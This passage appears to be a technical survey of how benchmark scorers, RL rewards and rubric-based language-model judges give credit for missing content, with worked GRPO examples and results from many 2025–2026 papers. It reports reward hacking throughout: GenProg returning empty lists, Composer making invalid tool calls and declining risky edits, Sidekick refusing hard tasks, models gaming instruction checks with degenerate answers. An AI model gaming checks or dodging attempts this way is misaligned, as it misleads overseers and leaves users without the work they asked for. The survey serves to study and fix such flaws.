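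Two further rules can make an omission lower the score by more than the missing field's share. A response that breaks the schema gets 0 for Value Accuracy, however many of its values are right. In the median schema every field is required, so leaving one out usually breaks it. The scorer also calculates an F1 over the field positions in the key and the output. For text, it sets Value Accuracy to 0 if that F1 is below 0.95. For images and audio, it multiplies Value Accuracy by the square of F1/0.90, up to a maximum of 1.

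Suppose the key has 20 values, and the model omits some optional ones but gets the rest right. With one missing, F1 is 0.974 and a text response still scores 0.95. With two missing, F1 is 0.947 and the text score drops from 0.90 to 0. The image rule is less strict, so an image response with two missing still scores 0.90, while ten missing values reduce its score from 0.50 to about 0.27.

The definition of Type Safety, another of the benchmark's measures, lacks this protection. Type Safety is the share of predicted values that have the right type, so a response with only one value scores 1 if that value has the right type, and an empty object gives 0/0. In the published results, Type Safety equals the rate of schema-valid responses to three decimal places for every model. This suggests that the scoring program gives 0 to any response that breaks the schema, which would provide the missing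 protection in practice.

*Benchy* (Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues, 2026) goes further and excludes blanks altogether. It presents a language for writing benchmarks. The language makes every field compulsory, does not accept null as a value, and has no lists. An output with a missing field is invalid and receives no score of its own, but it counts as 0 in the benchmark's average.

This rule prevents both vacuous passes and credit for blanks, but it has two drawbacks. The answer key can't contain blanks either, so a benchmark with a discount field can include an invoice without a discount only if the key uses a placeholder, such as "none" or a rate of 0. The rule also rewards guessing. Daniel and colleagues give an example invoice in which the total has a weight of 5 and four other fields have a weight of 1 each. A model that gets only the supplier wrong scores 8/9, or 0.89, while a model that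 leaves the supplier out scores 0. A model that can't read the supplier's name therefore does better by making one up. Singh and colleagues' benchmark creates the same incentive for required fields. *ExtractBench*, by contrast, treats a wrong value and a missing one alike.

### Answers missing from the denominator

The same problem can affect whole questions. The ConditionalQA benchmark asks questions about policy documents and expects each answer with any conditions attached to it. Xiao and Cai (2026) audited it and eight other benchmarks in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* and found that ConditionalQA's official evaluator ignores questions for which a model has submitted no prediction.

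The evaluator leaves missing predictions out of the average. It goes through all the reference questions and sets the score for a missing prediction to zero, but it adds a score to the running total only if the prediction exists. If I is the set of questions and M the set with predictions, the evaluator divides by the size of M when it should divide by the size of I.

Xiao and Cai demonstrated this with prediction files they built from the 285 reference answers in the development set:

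| Prediction file | Official evaluator | Revised evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| All 285 answers correct | 1 | 1 |
| One answer missing, 284 correct | 1 | 284/285 |
| One answer wrong, 284 correct | 284/285 | 284/285 |
| No predictions | division error | 0 |

One omission changes the score little, but the effect grows quickly. A model that answers 200 of the 285 questions correctly should score 0.70. If 50 of its 85 wrong answers went missing, the official evaluator would give it 200/235, or 0.85. Omissions can be accidental. Xiao and Cai point out that a prediction can go missing because the model produced invalid output when the interface expected JSON. A formatting failure on a hard question could then raise the score. The official evaluator reliably exposes omissions only when they empty a whole scoring category, which makes it divide by zero and crash.

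In the revised evaluator, Xiao and Cai moved the line that adds up scores so that it runs for every question. A missing prediction now counts as zero, and a category with no questions gets null. Some ConditionalQA questions have no answer, so the correct response is an empty list. Submitting an empty list for these questions can still earn full credit, but submitting nothing gets zero.

The audit doesn't show that any published score was too high. Complete prediction files, including a set published with an earlier paper, score the same under both versions. Xiao and Cai's incomplete files were test inputs rather than results from a model.

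Leaving questions out can noticeably change a ranking, as Singh and colleagues' leaderboard shows. They didn't run Phi-4 on meeting transcripts because its context limit was too small. Transcripts were by far the hardest source, with a best Value Accuracy of 0.237 against 0.830 for text, so skipping them would have raised Phi-4's average. Singh and colleagues therefore multiply each model's overall score by the share of records it attempted. Phi-4's seven measures average about 0.850, which would have placed it eighth or ninth of 21. Because it attempted 5,209 of 5,324 records, its score fell to 0.831 and it came 18th.

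## How training on such a reward favours leaving things out

A scorer that counts vacuous passes gives an inaccurate measure of a model's ability, and using it as a training reward also changes the model. Reinforcement learning samples outputs, scores them and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If an omission gets full marks, it becomes more frequent, even if the model only occasionally left things out at first.

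### When an omission earns more than an attempt

Suppose a check applies only when an output contains a certain feature, such as the subtotal on the invoice. If the model includes the feature and passes the check with probability p, its average reward from that check is p. If it leaves the feature out, the reward is always 1, so omission gives a higher average reward whenever p is below 1. A model that gets the subtotal right 95% of the time still receives 0.05 less on average by including it, and a model that always gets it right receives the same reward either way.

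A developer can add a bonus b for including the feature. An attempt then earns p + b, which beats an omission only if

*b > 1 − p*

A bonus of 0.1 is enough to keep a feature in the output only if the model gets it right more than 90% of the time. The bonus has to be larger when several checks depend on the same feature. Removing the invoice's lines, for example, makes C2, C4 and C6 all pass vacuously, so if an attempt to include the lines passes each check with probability 0.9, the bonus has to exceed 0.3.

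Since the gain from omission is 1 − p, training most strongly favours omitting the features that the model gets wrong most often. Suppose it gets descriptions right 98% of the time and tax numbers 40% of the time. Omitting the descriptions gains 0.02, which may be lost in the noise of training, while omitting the tax numbers gains 0.60. Vagueness can increase the reward for the same reason. *StepGap* (2026), which checks steps of reasoning, gives a small bonus when it detects a contradiction. Its designers avoided a penalty because they expected it to encourage vaguer claims, which fewer checks can reject.

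A large bonus causes the opposite problem. Like a rule that every invoice must have a discount, it rewards invention. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a model answers chemistry questions by calling software tools. One version of the reward gave credit for the calls that a question required and did not penalise others. The model made 18.33 calls per question, against 3.15 in the reference solutions, and in 97% of episodes it reached its call limit without answering.

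### One group of eight responses

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares responses to the same prompt with each other. It samples a group of them, scores each one and calculates an *advantage*:

*advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation*

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two correct subtotals, four wrong ones and two omissions. If an omission scores 1, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. If it scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433.

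| Responses | Advantage if an omission scores 1 | Advantage if an omission scores 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct attempts | +1 | +1.73 |
| 4 wrong attempts | −1 | −0.58 |
| 2 omissions | +1 | −0.58 |

In the first column, training reinforces an omission exactly as much as a correct answer. Worse, it discourages writing a subtotal at all, because the six attempts have an average advantage of −0.33, even though a third of them were right. In the second column, the attempts average +0.19, so training encourages them. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) reports that credit for absent content can reverse an advantage's sign in this way when a language model does the scoring.

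Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small vacuous gains. Suppose a scorer runs ten checks and every response passes nine of them. On the tenth, six responses include a wrong subtotal and score 0.9 overall, while two omit the subtotal and score 1.0. The two that omit it get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, the same values they would get if the subtotal check were the only one.

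If all eight responses earn the same reward, the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains that standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, so the group has no effect on what the model learns from the reward. This makes a learned omission hard to reverse. If every response in a group omits the subtotal, the scores are equal whether the scorer gives an omission 1 or 0. If the model attempts a subtotal in 1% of its responses and gets a third of those right, only about 2.6% of groups contain a correct attempt for a repaired scorer to reward.

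### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers also use scorers without reinforcement learning. In *best-of-n selection*, a program samples n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. In data filtering, the developer keeps the highest-scoring outputs as examples for further training. Both methods have the same bias. In the group of eight, four responses tie for the highest score, so a random choice among them returns an omission half the time, although only a quarter of the responses were omissions. If the two correct responses each lose a point on some other check, the choice is always an omission.

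*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures this bias as *selection error*, the share of pairs differing in true quality for which the scorer prefers the worse output. A tie counts as half an error. According to the paper, the same distortion affects both best-of-n selection and the sign of an advantage. If a wrong subtotal and a missing one are equally bad, 12 pairs in the group of eight differ in quality. The scorer ranks eight of these pairs correctly and ties on the four that pair a correct attempt with an omission, so its selection error is 2/12, or 0.17.

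In the experiments, a small model explained why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, and a program worked out exactly which facts had mattered. One reward checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. Extra facts did not lower the reward, so the model padded its explanations. The reward reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Another reward, based only on the stated decision, had a much higher selection error (0.504 against 0.208) but did less damage. Almost every response received full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. A scorer's faults affect training only when the sampled responses differ in reward, so vacuous credit does little harm where attempts nearly always pass.

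In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), Chen, Kulikov and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest share of supported claims, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the selected answers. Precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell by more than 25%. The selected answers also taught the model a new format with long reasoning, so the filtering may not account for the whole drop. Still, one would expect filtering to cause some drop, since leaving out doubtful claims is an easy way to raise precision.

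For reinforcement learning they used a slightly different measure, F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer with no claims scores 0, one supported claim scores 0.5, and fifty supported claims score 0.98. Under plain precision, F/T, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim's chance of being supported is higher than the current score, so an answer with no errors can never gain by saying more. Under F/(T + 1), an answer whose nine claims are all supported gains on average from a tenth if that claim is more than 90% likely to be supported.

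With this measure as the only reward, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0 per answer. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that training on factuality alone makes answers shorter and less detailed, so their results suggest that the reward's exact formula matters. However, some of the added facts had little to do with the question, and a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time.

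### Training on instruction checks alone

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) examined what a model loses when it is rewarded only for passing checks. They used IFBench, a benchmark that adds constraints to ordinary requests and uses programs to check whether responses meet them. No program checks whether the response answers the request, so they had language models rate that separately from 1 to 10.

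Existing models showed the problem. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received only the request, it wrote an explanation rated 9.33. When the request also required the response to contain exactly five numbers, its response of "No. 0 1 2 3 4," passed the check but was rated 2.00. Yoon and colleagues also compared three pairs of published OLMo 3 models from before and after reinforcement learning. In each pair, the later model satisfied more constraints but gave worse answers.

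They then trained five model configurations themselves. Four were Qwen3 models, with 1.7 or 4 billion parameters and with or without extended reasoning, and the fifth was the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3. The training data was 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each. GRPO compared eight responses per prompt, and the reward was the share of constraints passed. They also trained each configuration with their own method, CALIF, under matched settings.

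| Average of five configurations | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Checks only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF adds an estimate of how well a response fits the request. A frozen copy of the starting model calculates ℓ, the average log-probability of the response's words and word fragments, given the request without its constraints. Before training, the starting model also writes two reference responses, one with the constraints in view and one without. Their values, ℓ₀ and ℓ₁, set the limits of an acceptable range. If v is the share of constraints passed, the reward is:

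| Value of ℓ | Reward |
|---|---|
| below ℓ₀ | v |
| from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁ | v + 0.1 if v is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| above ℓ₁ | 0 |

If ℓ₀ happens to be larger than ℓ₁, the reward is v up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

The upper limit guards against repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so has a high ℓ. When the researchers gave the smallest model a bonus that simply rose with likelihood, its responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens and were very repetitive, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Removing only the lower limit reduced quality to 2.16, the same as with no bonus.

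CALIF raised constraint satisfaction less than half as much as training on checks alone, but much of the larger gain came from poor answers. Among responses that failed before training and passed afterwards, quality fell by 2.05 points with checks alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. The usual remedy, a stronger penalty for departing from the starting model, did not work as well as CALIF. On the smallest model, a penalty strong enough to preserve quality raised constraint satisfaction only from 22.22 to 23.00, while CALIF raised it to 28.78.

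The bonus of 0.1 looks too small by the inequality above, yet even 0.001 preserved quality on the smallest model. GRPO's scaling may explain this. When all the responses in a group pass their checks, their rewards differ only by the bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that small difference into a full-sized advantage.

Only some of these constraints can be satisfied vacuously. An empty response satisfies a ban on certain words or a limit on repetition. One prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function in which no word occurs more than five times, and the model trained on checks alone answered "config", which passed because there was only one word to count. An empty response would fail "exactly five numbers", however, so the string of digits passed a weak check rather than a vacuous one.

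Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDecorator*, describe more weak checks of this kind. For example, a model asked for a blog title in double angle brackets can pass by returning the placeholder "title" in those brackets. The researchers added a language-model check of whether the response fulfils the user's intent, which reduced the rate of such tricks on a set of trap instructions from 14.53% to 7.60%.

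Yoon and colleagues don't report separate results for the constraints that an empty response would satisfy, so we can't tell how much vacuous passes contributed to their averages. The closest breakdown is by type of constraint. Constraints on words were the hardest for the untrained models, and for these the checks-only reward produced the largest gain in satisfaction, the largest loss of quality and much shorter responses. That fits the prediction that training removes hard features first. But the responses mostly lost the answer itself, which no check covered, so the study is stronger evidence about untested content than about vacuous passes.

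### Cases in which a system learned to omit

The clearest case comes from GenProg, a program that repairs software by evolving variants of it and keeping those that pass more tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, recounts how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests measured whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed vacuously in the strict sense, since an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. Simple trial and selection was enough to produce this result, without a language model.

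Among language models, the best-documented production case is Composer, a coding model that Cursor trains on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report two forms of avoidance in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, one of which involved invalid tool calls. The team had been discarding examples that contained such calls, much as the ConditionalQA evaluator leaves missing predictions out of its average. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The team fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

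Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing fell steeply until the team noticed and changed the reward. In both cases an omission earned 0 and a bad attempt earned less than 0, so omission was the better choice whenever an attempt's expected reward was negative. As with the inequality, the tasks that meet this condition are the hard ones. Jackson and colleagues don't say how often either behaviour occurred.

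Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* describes similar behaviour in Sidekick, an assistant for merchants that the company trained with GRPO. On difficult tasks, the model explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting them. The reward combined syntax checks with verdicts from language-model judges, and Shopify had to revise both.

*Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that was supposed to produce slides but called a review tool on all 35 of its turns. It made no slides, yet the tool always reported success, and the agent received a small reward of 0.35. Earlier in training, it had taken two useful actions before starting the same loop. A review of a presentation with no slides has nothing to examine, though this tool would also have reported success on a full one, so the fault is more than a missing check that slides exist.

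In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that counted citations, legal terms and words. The prompt required a final line with the answer, but the reward did not check for it. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, and accuracy fell with it, from 50.0% to 7.2%. The trained model was right on 65.7% of the roughly 35 questions it answered, compared with 55.6% of those it answered before training, so it had probably not lost much legal ability.

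Sahoo and Shenk also sketch a proof that never answering is an optimal policy for this reward. If a response can contain the same citations, terms and number of words with or without an answer, leaving the answer out doesn't lower the reward. Omitting it earns strictly more when some of the answers are short, because short responses earn less. But the experiment doesn't establish that the model learned to avoid answering. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, and the reward kept rising with length beyond that limit. By the second half of training, responses averaged 250 tokens, so the limit may have cut off the last line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the trained model under a higher limit.

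None of these reports compares two training runs that differ only in how the scorer treats an omission. They show that models learn to leave things out when that raises the reward, but not how much of the change a vacuous pass alone would cause.

### Learning only from failures

A training method could ignore passes if they are unreliable. Xu and colleagues propose this for the weak checks described in the opening section, whose rejections were far more reliable than their passes because they test only necessary conditions for a correct answer. Ordinary GRPO, by contrast, treats every pass as a success to reinforce.

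Their method, Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO), lowers the probability of rejected responses and treats accepted ones as unlabelled. This suppression weakens once the model is much less likely to produce a response than the starting model was. NOPO also multiplies the suppression by the share of responses in the group that passed. A group in which every response failed therefore has no effect, since it doesn't show what the model should do differently.

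Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on programming, logic and mathematics problems with incomplete checks, then scored the models with full test suites or reference answers. The figures below show the percentage of problems with at least one correct sample out of 16, averaged over five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.85 | 48.93 | 52.86 |
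| Qwen3-8B | 44.94 | 48.27 | 52.13 |

These results come from training and testing on the same problems, although training used only the incomplete checks. NOPO's advantage also held on new problems. After training on one programming benchmark, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 29.49 on three others with NOPO and 23.30 with GRPO, compared with 23.66 before training. GRPO increased the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while NOPO reduced it from 20.7% to 16.6%.

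NOPO is less useful when a user wants a single answer. On the CodeContests benchmark, one sample from the smaller model was correct 26.87% of the time after NOPO and 37.23% after GRPO. With 512 samples per problem, NOPO scored higher, at 66.95% against 48.54%. On mathematics, NOPO did only a little better than GRPO, and slightly worse with the larger model, because the checker detected only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, leaving few failures to learn from.

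These experiments don't cover vacuous passes, and NOPO would only partly correct for them. In the group of eight, it would no longer directly reinforce the two omissions, and it would suppress the four wrong subtotals at half strength because half the responses passed. But the probability removed from the wrong subtotals has to go to other responses, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that failures provide no information about which ones. NOPO never suppresses an omission that always passes, so the omission can gain as much probability from this shift as a correct subtotal.

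## Language-model judges that credit missing content

A program can check whether a subtotal adds up, but not whether medical advice is sound or a legal answer is complete. To score answers like these, developers write a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt, and a language model judges which criteria a response meets. A response can earn points for content it lacks if it avoids a mistake only by not addressing the subject, or if the judge wrongly decides that the content is there.

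### Adding up a rubric

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. For each question, a language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria with the help of a reference answer. During training, a judge model marked each criterion as met (1) or not met (0). In one version of the method, the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

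*reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ*

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and cⱼ is the judge's mark. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. The rubrics also listed pitfalls, which are common or dangerous mistakes, with a weight of 0.9. Gunjal and colleagues phrased these positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a response earned points for avoiding them.

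An empty response contains no misinformation, so it passes the check for this pitfall. If the rubric's only other criterion is an essential one, a judge that makes no errors gives the empty response 0.9/1.9, or 0.47. This is an ordinary vacuous pass, because "every claim is true" holds for a response with no claims.

### Points for avoiding a mistake

Many rubrics name a mistake directly, such as "gives an unsafe dose", and assign it negative points. The scorer then needs a rule for responses that don't make the mistake.

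Some rubric-based rewards give a response credit for avoiding a pitfall. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) records a 1 when a response meets a positive criterion or avoids a pitfall, and its baseline reward is the weighted share of 1s. The reward formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) also gives this credit, although that paper's datasets contained only positive weights.

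Another rule is to deduct points when a response shows a fault and otherwise leave the score unchanged. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, gives its judge this rule. In *RubricHub*, a collection of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise tell the model that writes the penalties to make them "add 0" if the response doesn't trigger them.

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, uses a stricter rule. It calculates the score from positive criteria alone, so avoiding a pitfall earns nothing. A confirmed pitfall removes the credit for the answer and for every positive criterion.

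Suppose an adult with a fever asks how much of a painkiller to take. The rubric has four criteria:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| States a safe, effective dose | +6 |
| Lists warning signs that call for a doctor | +4 |
| Gives an unsafe dose | −6 |
| Recommends an unnecessary antibiotic | −4 |

The next table shows the scores of five responses under each rule, assuming the judge makes no errors. The first rule divides by all 20 points, and the other two divide by the 10 positive points.

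| Response | Pay for avoidance | Deduct only | Cancel credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe dose and warning signs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warning signs only | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Safe dose and an unnecessary antibiotic | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "Please ask a pharmacist" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe dose and warning signs | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

The referral to a pharmacist earns half the points under the first rule because it contains neither of the two mistakes.

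Fan and Yoon remove this credit with an offset. They first add up the points as the first rule does, then subtract B, the points that a response gets for avoiding every mistake, and divide by the points that remain:

*R = (Σ wₖmₖ − B) / P, where P = Σ wₖ − B*

All weights wₖ are positive here, and mₖ is 1 when the response meets the requirement or avoids the mistake. In the example, B and P are both 10. The referral gets (10 − 10)/10 = 0, and the other responses get the scores in the "deduct only" column.

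In the example, the offset does not change the responses' GRPO advantages. Every score in the first column equals half the score in the second plus 0.5, and the advantage formula cancels both the shift and the scaling. The offset does matter when scores are compared with a fixed threshold or averaged over different rubrics. Li and colleagues, for example, select training examples that score above 0.6. The response with only warning signs would pass that threshold under the first rule but not under the second.

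The offset also doesn't remove the incentive to omit the dose. Suppose the model gives a safe dose with probability p and an unsafe one otherwise. Including a dose changes the total by 6p − 6(1 − p) points on average, which is negative if p is below 0.5, while omitting it changes the total by 0. This resembles the incentive that led Cursor's Composer to avoid risky edits, though here the developer may want it, since a model that gets doses wrong more than half the time shouldn't recommend any.

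Raising negative scores to 0, as Fan and Yoon's training reward does, weakens the deterrent, because the unsafe dose in the last row would then score the same as the referral. Cancelling credit has the same problem when a response has earned nothing, because adding a dose can't lower its score. But if the response already lists the warning signs, adding a dose risks 0.40 for a chance of 1.00, which raises the expected score only if p is above 0.4.

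*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) combines requirements and mistakes in a single verdict. It groups related criteria and gives each group a "failure clause", such as delaying urgent care. A group earns credit only if the response meets all its criteria and the clause doesn't apply. A response therefore gets no credit just for avoiding the failure, and extra content within the group can't make up for committing it. The drawback is that a response that meets most of a group's criteria, but not all, gets no credit for them.

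Some negative criteria penalize an empty response, because saying nothing avoids only the mistakes that require the response to contain something. The pitfall prompt used by Yazdani and colleagues also covers omissions, so a response commits the pitfall if it "fails to include what the pitfall requires". The referral to a pharmacist would therefore lose points for the pitfall "Doesn't mention warning signs".

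Yazdani and colleagues' method replaces the sum of points with an estimate of overall quality, much as an exam board estimates ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. It assumes that better responses are more likely to pass every criterion. This assumption fails for mistakes that an empty response can't make, because the empty response always passes and a fairly good attempt sometimes fails. The estimate still rises with each mistake avoided, so changing how points are combined doesn't by itself remove credit for missing content.

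Developers could drop negative criteria altogether. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with and without them. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, the model scored 63.2 with them and 66.2 without. The researchers attribute the lower score to judges' low accuracy on negative criteria, which can be confusing. Under their grading instructions, if the criterion is "Is overly verbose" and the response is concise, the judge has to answer "false", although the response is good.

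A rubric without penalties can encourage a model to add content at the expense of accuracy. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something and 8.6% depended on correctness or the absence of something undesirable. After a model was trained on medical questions with a strong judge, judges that used the rubric preferred its response to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, judges from the same panel preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4%. The trained model's responses were more complete but also longer and less accurate. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the link between these changes and the rubrics' weighting as a correlation, since they didn't train on a rebalanced rubric.

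The same percentages give a rough idea of how many points an empty response could earn. If it passed every criterion in the second category, it would collect about 8.6% of the weight in these rubrics and 22.5% in HealthBench's. That would require a scorer that gives credit for avoidance, and an empty response should still fail the criteria in this category that ask for a correct statement.

### Credit for a requirement the response doesn't meet

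A judge can also credit missing content when the criterion is positive. Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires a question about where the patient lives. The judge marks it as met for a response that mentions that guidelines differ between regions but contains no question and no schedule.

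Fan and Yoon call this *Vacuous Credit*: a high score for a criterion although the response lacks the information or action that the criterion requires. Their formula measures how much of the reward comes from it:

*v = (1/P) Σ wₖmₖeₖ*

The sum covers only positive criteria that ask for specific information or an action. As before, mₖ is 1 if the judge gives credit. The new term, eₖ, is 1 if the response omits the required content completely and 0 otherwise. Subtracting v from the reward removes only the undeserved points.

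Suppose a response to the question about fever says only that doses vary and that some symptoms are serious. If the judge marks the warning signs as listed, the response gets 4/10, or 0.40. All of that is Vacuous Credit, so the corrected reward is 0.

Vacuous Credit is an error by the judge, unlike a vacuous pass, which is a correct judgment. "Gives no unsafe dose" is true of a response that gives no dose, so even a perfect judge would pass it vacuously. "Lists the warning signs" is false of a response that lists none, so a judge that awards the points is giving Vacuous Credit. A more accurate judge would reduce Vacuous Credit, but it would still award points for avoided mistakes until the developer changed the scoring rule. The term also doesn't cover a judge that passes criteria that have nothing to apply to because its instructions say to.

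The boundary is less clear when the criterion is vague. For example, a remark about regional guidelines arguably meets the criterion "considers the patient's location". Such a criterion is a weak check, and its wording is at fault. Fan and Yoon include such cases in Vacuous Credit and list both vague criteria and unsupported judgments as causes.

Mahmoud and colleagues independently found similar errors in science as well as medicine. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with one judge and compared that judge's verdicts with those of three stronger models. They counted an award as incorrect if all three rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the incorrect share of newly earned awards for medical responses rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

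A language model then sorted 53,447 incorrect awards by cause. In 34.6% of them, the judge had credited the response with something it didn't say. In 17.9% of all incorrect awards, the required claim was missing and the judge had inferred it from context, which is close to Fan and Yoon's definition. In another 16.6%, the main claim was there but a required reason, contrast or qualifier was missing. The weaker judge made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both.

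Asking the same judge again is unlikely to reveal that it credited missing content. Yazdani and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the same responses three times, and all three verdicts agreed in about 96% of cases, but a judge that consistently infers missing content would agree with itself just as often.

### Rising rewards and the deletion test

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench conversations, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-5.4-mini. They then scored the models on separate test conversations with three stronger judges, counting a criterion as satisfied only if all three agreed. In both runs, the training reward rose while the stronger judges' scores fell.

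A separate audit by a stronger model found Vacuous Credit throughout training. Fan and Yoon say it persisted but not that it grew, so it doesn't explain the whole rise in reward. The stronger judges used a different prompt from the training judge, which may explain part of the gap between their scores, but probably not why the scores moved in opposite directions.

Fan and Yoon tested the judges more directly with a deletion test. They took 1,000 responses that the judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 make two edited copies of each. GPT-5.5 removed everything needed to meet a particular criterion from one copy, leaving the generic statements, and removed generic statements from the other, leaving the required content. The table shows how often a criterion credited in the intact response was still credited after each edit.

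| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A perfect judge, given perfect edits, would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. Compared with the control edit, deleting the required content made a difference of only 11 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 25 for GPT-5.4-mini. The control is needed because any edit can change a judge's verdict, though the control edit did so in only 5% to 7% of cases.

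The 82.0% is not the share of training awards that were undeserved, because many of the original responses probably did contain the required content. The test measures whether the judge would have noticed if that content were missing. If GPT-5.5's editing left traces of the required content, some of the surviving awards were justified and the first column is too high. However, incomplete editing would have to be very common to explain figures this large.

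In training, an undeserved award can reverse the sign of a response's GRPO advantage, as full marks for an omission did in the group of eight responses. Fan and Yoon report that removing undeserved awards from recorded groups sometimes reversed the sign, but they don't say how often.

### Crediting the weakest of three scores

MetaRubric, the training method that Fan and Yoon propose, asks the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 on each criterion:

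- *Satisfaction* is how well the response fulfils the requirement.
- *Coverage* is whether the response contains the required information or action.
- *Support* is whether the response and the permitted evidence back up that fulfilment.

The criterion's score is the lowest of the three:

*score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)*

If the judge gives the stent response 1 for satisfaction but 0 for coverage, the criterion earns 0. Coverage alone isn't enough either, because a response that states the wrong sample size covers the subject without satisfying the criterion. Coverage works as an existence requirement, enforced by the judge rather than by a program. For a negative criterion, the three scores measure avoidance, which still earns nothing because of the offset.

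The same judge gives all three scores in one reply, so an error in one score may also affect the others. For example, a judge that reads a remark about regions as a question about the patient's location could get both satisfaction and coverage wrong. MetaRubric therefore adds a test on most tasks, in which a different, small model answers multiple-choice questions about the relevant facts using only the response. If the response leaves a fact out, this model has to guess. The share of correct answers, weighted by importance, has a coefficient of 0.3 in the reward, while the rubric score has a coefficient of 1.

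MetaRubric also changes the rubric during training. It gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails. A language model also proposes clearer wording, such as "asks for" the patient's location instead of "considers" it. MetaRubric accepts a rewording only if it brings the verdicts closer to reference judgments on other responses and a separate review finds the requirement unchanged. Each training prompt has a counterpart with one relevant fact altered, so a generic answer is less likely to suit both.

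The clearest results come from PubMedQA. Experts labeled its 500 test questions yes, no or maybe, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on a judge's rating.

| Model | GRPO with a fixed rubric | Best other training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The gains over ordinary GRPO are 6.00, 6.80 and 20.40 percentage points. Against the best of three other variants of the training algorithm, they are only 0.2 to 1.8 points, or one to nine questions. Fan and Yoon trained each configuration only once, so differences this small could be due to chance. The large gain for Gemma-e2b also reflects ordinary GRPO's poor performance on that model as much as it reflects Vacuous Credit, since the other variants recovered most of the gain without checking for missing content.

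An ablation, which removes one part of a method to measure its contribution, gives a better estimate of the evidence checks' effect. Fan and Yoon scored criteria on satisfaction alone and dropped a related limit on unsupported claims elsewhere in the response. Scores fell by 1.22 points on HealthBench's hardest conversations and by 2.59 on questions about dental X-rays. Keeping the rubric's wording and weights fixed lowered scores more, by 3.17 and 4.40 points. These benchmarks measure the quality of the final answers, not how much Vacuous Credit remained.

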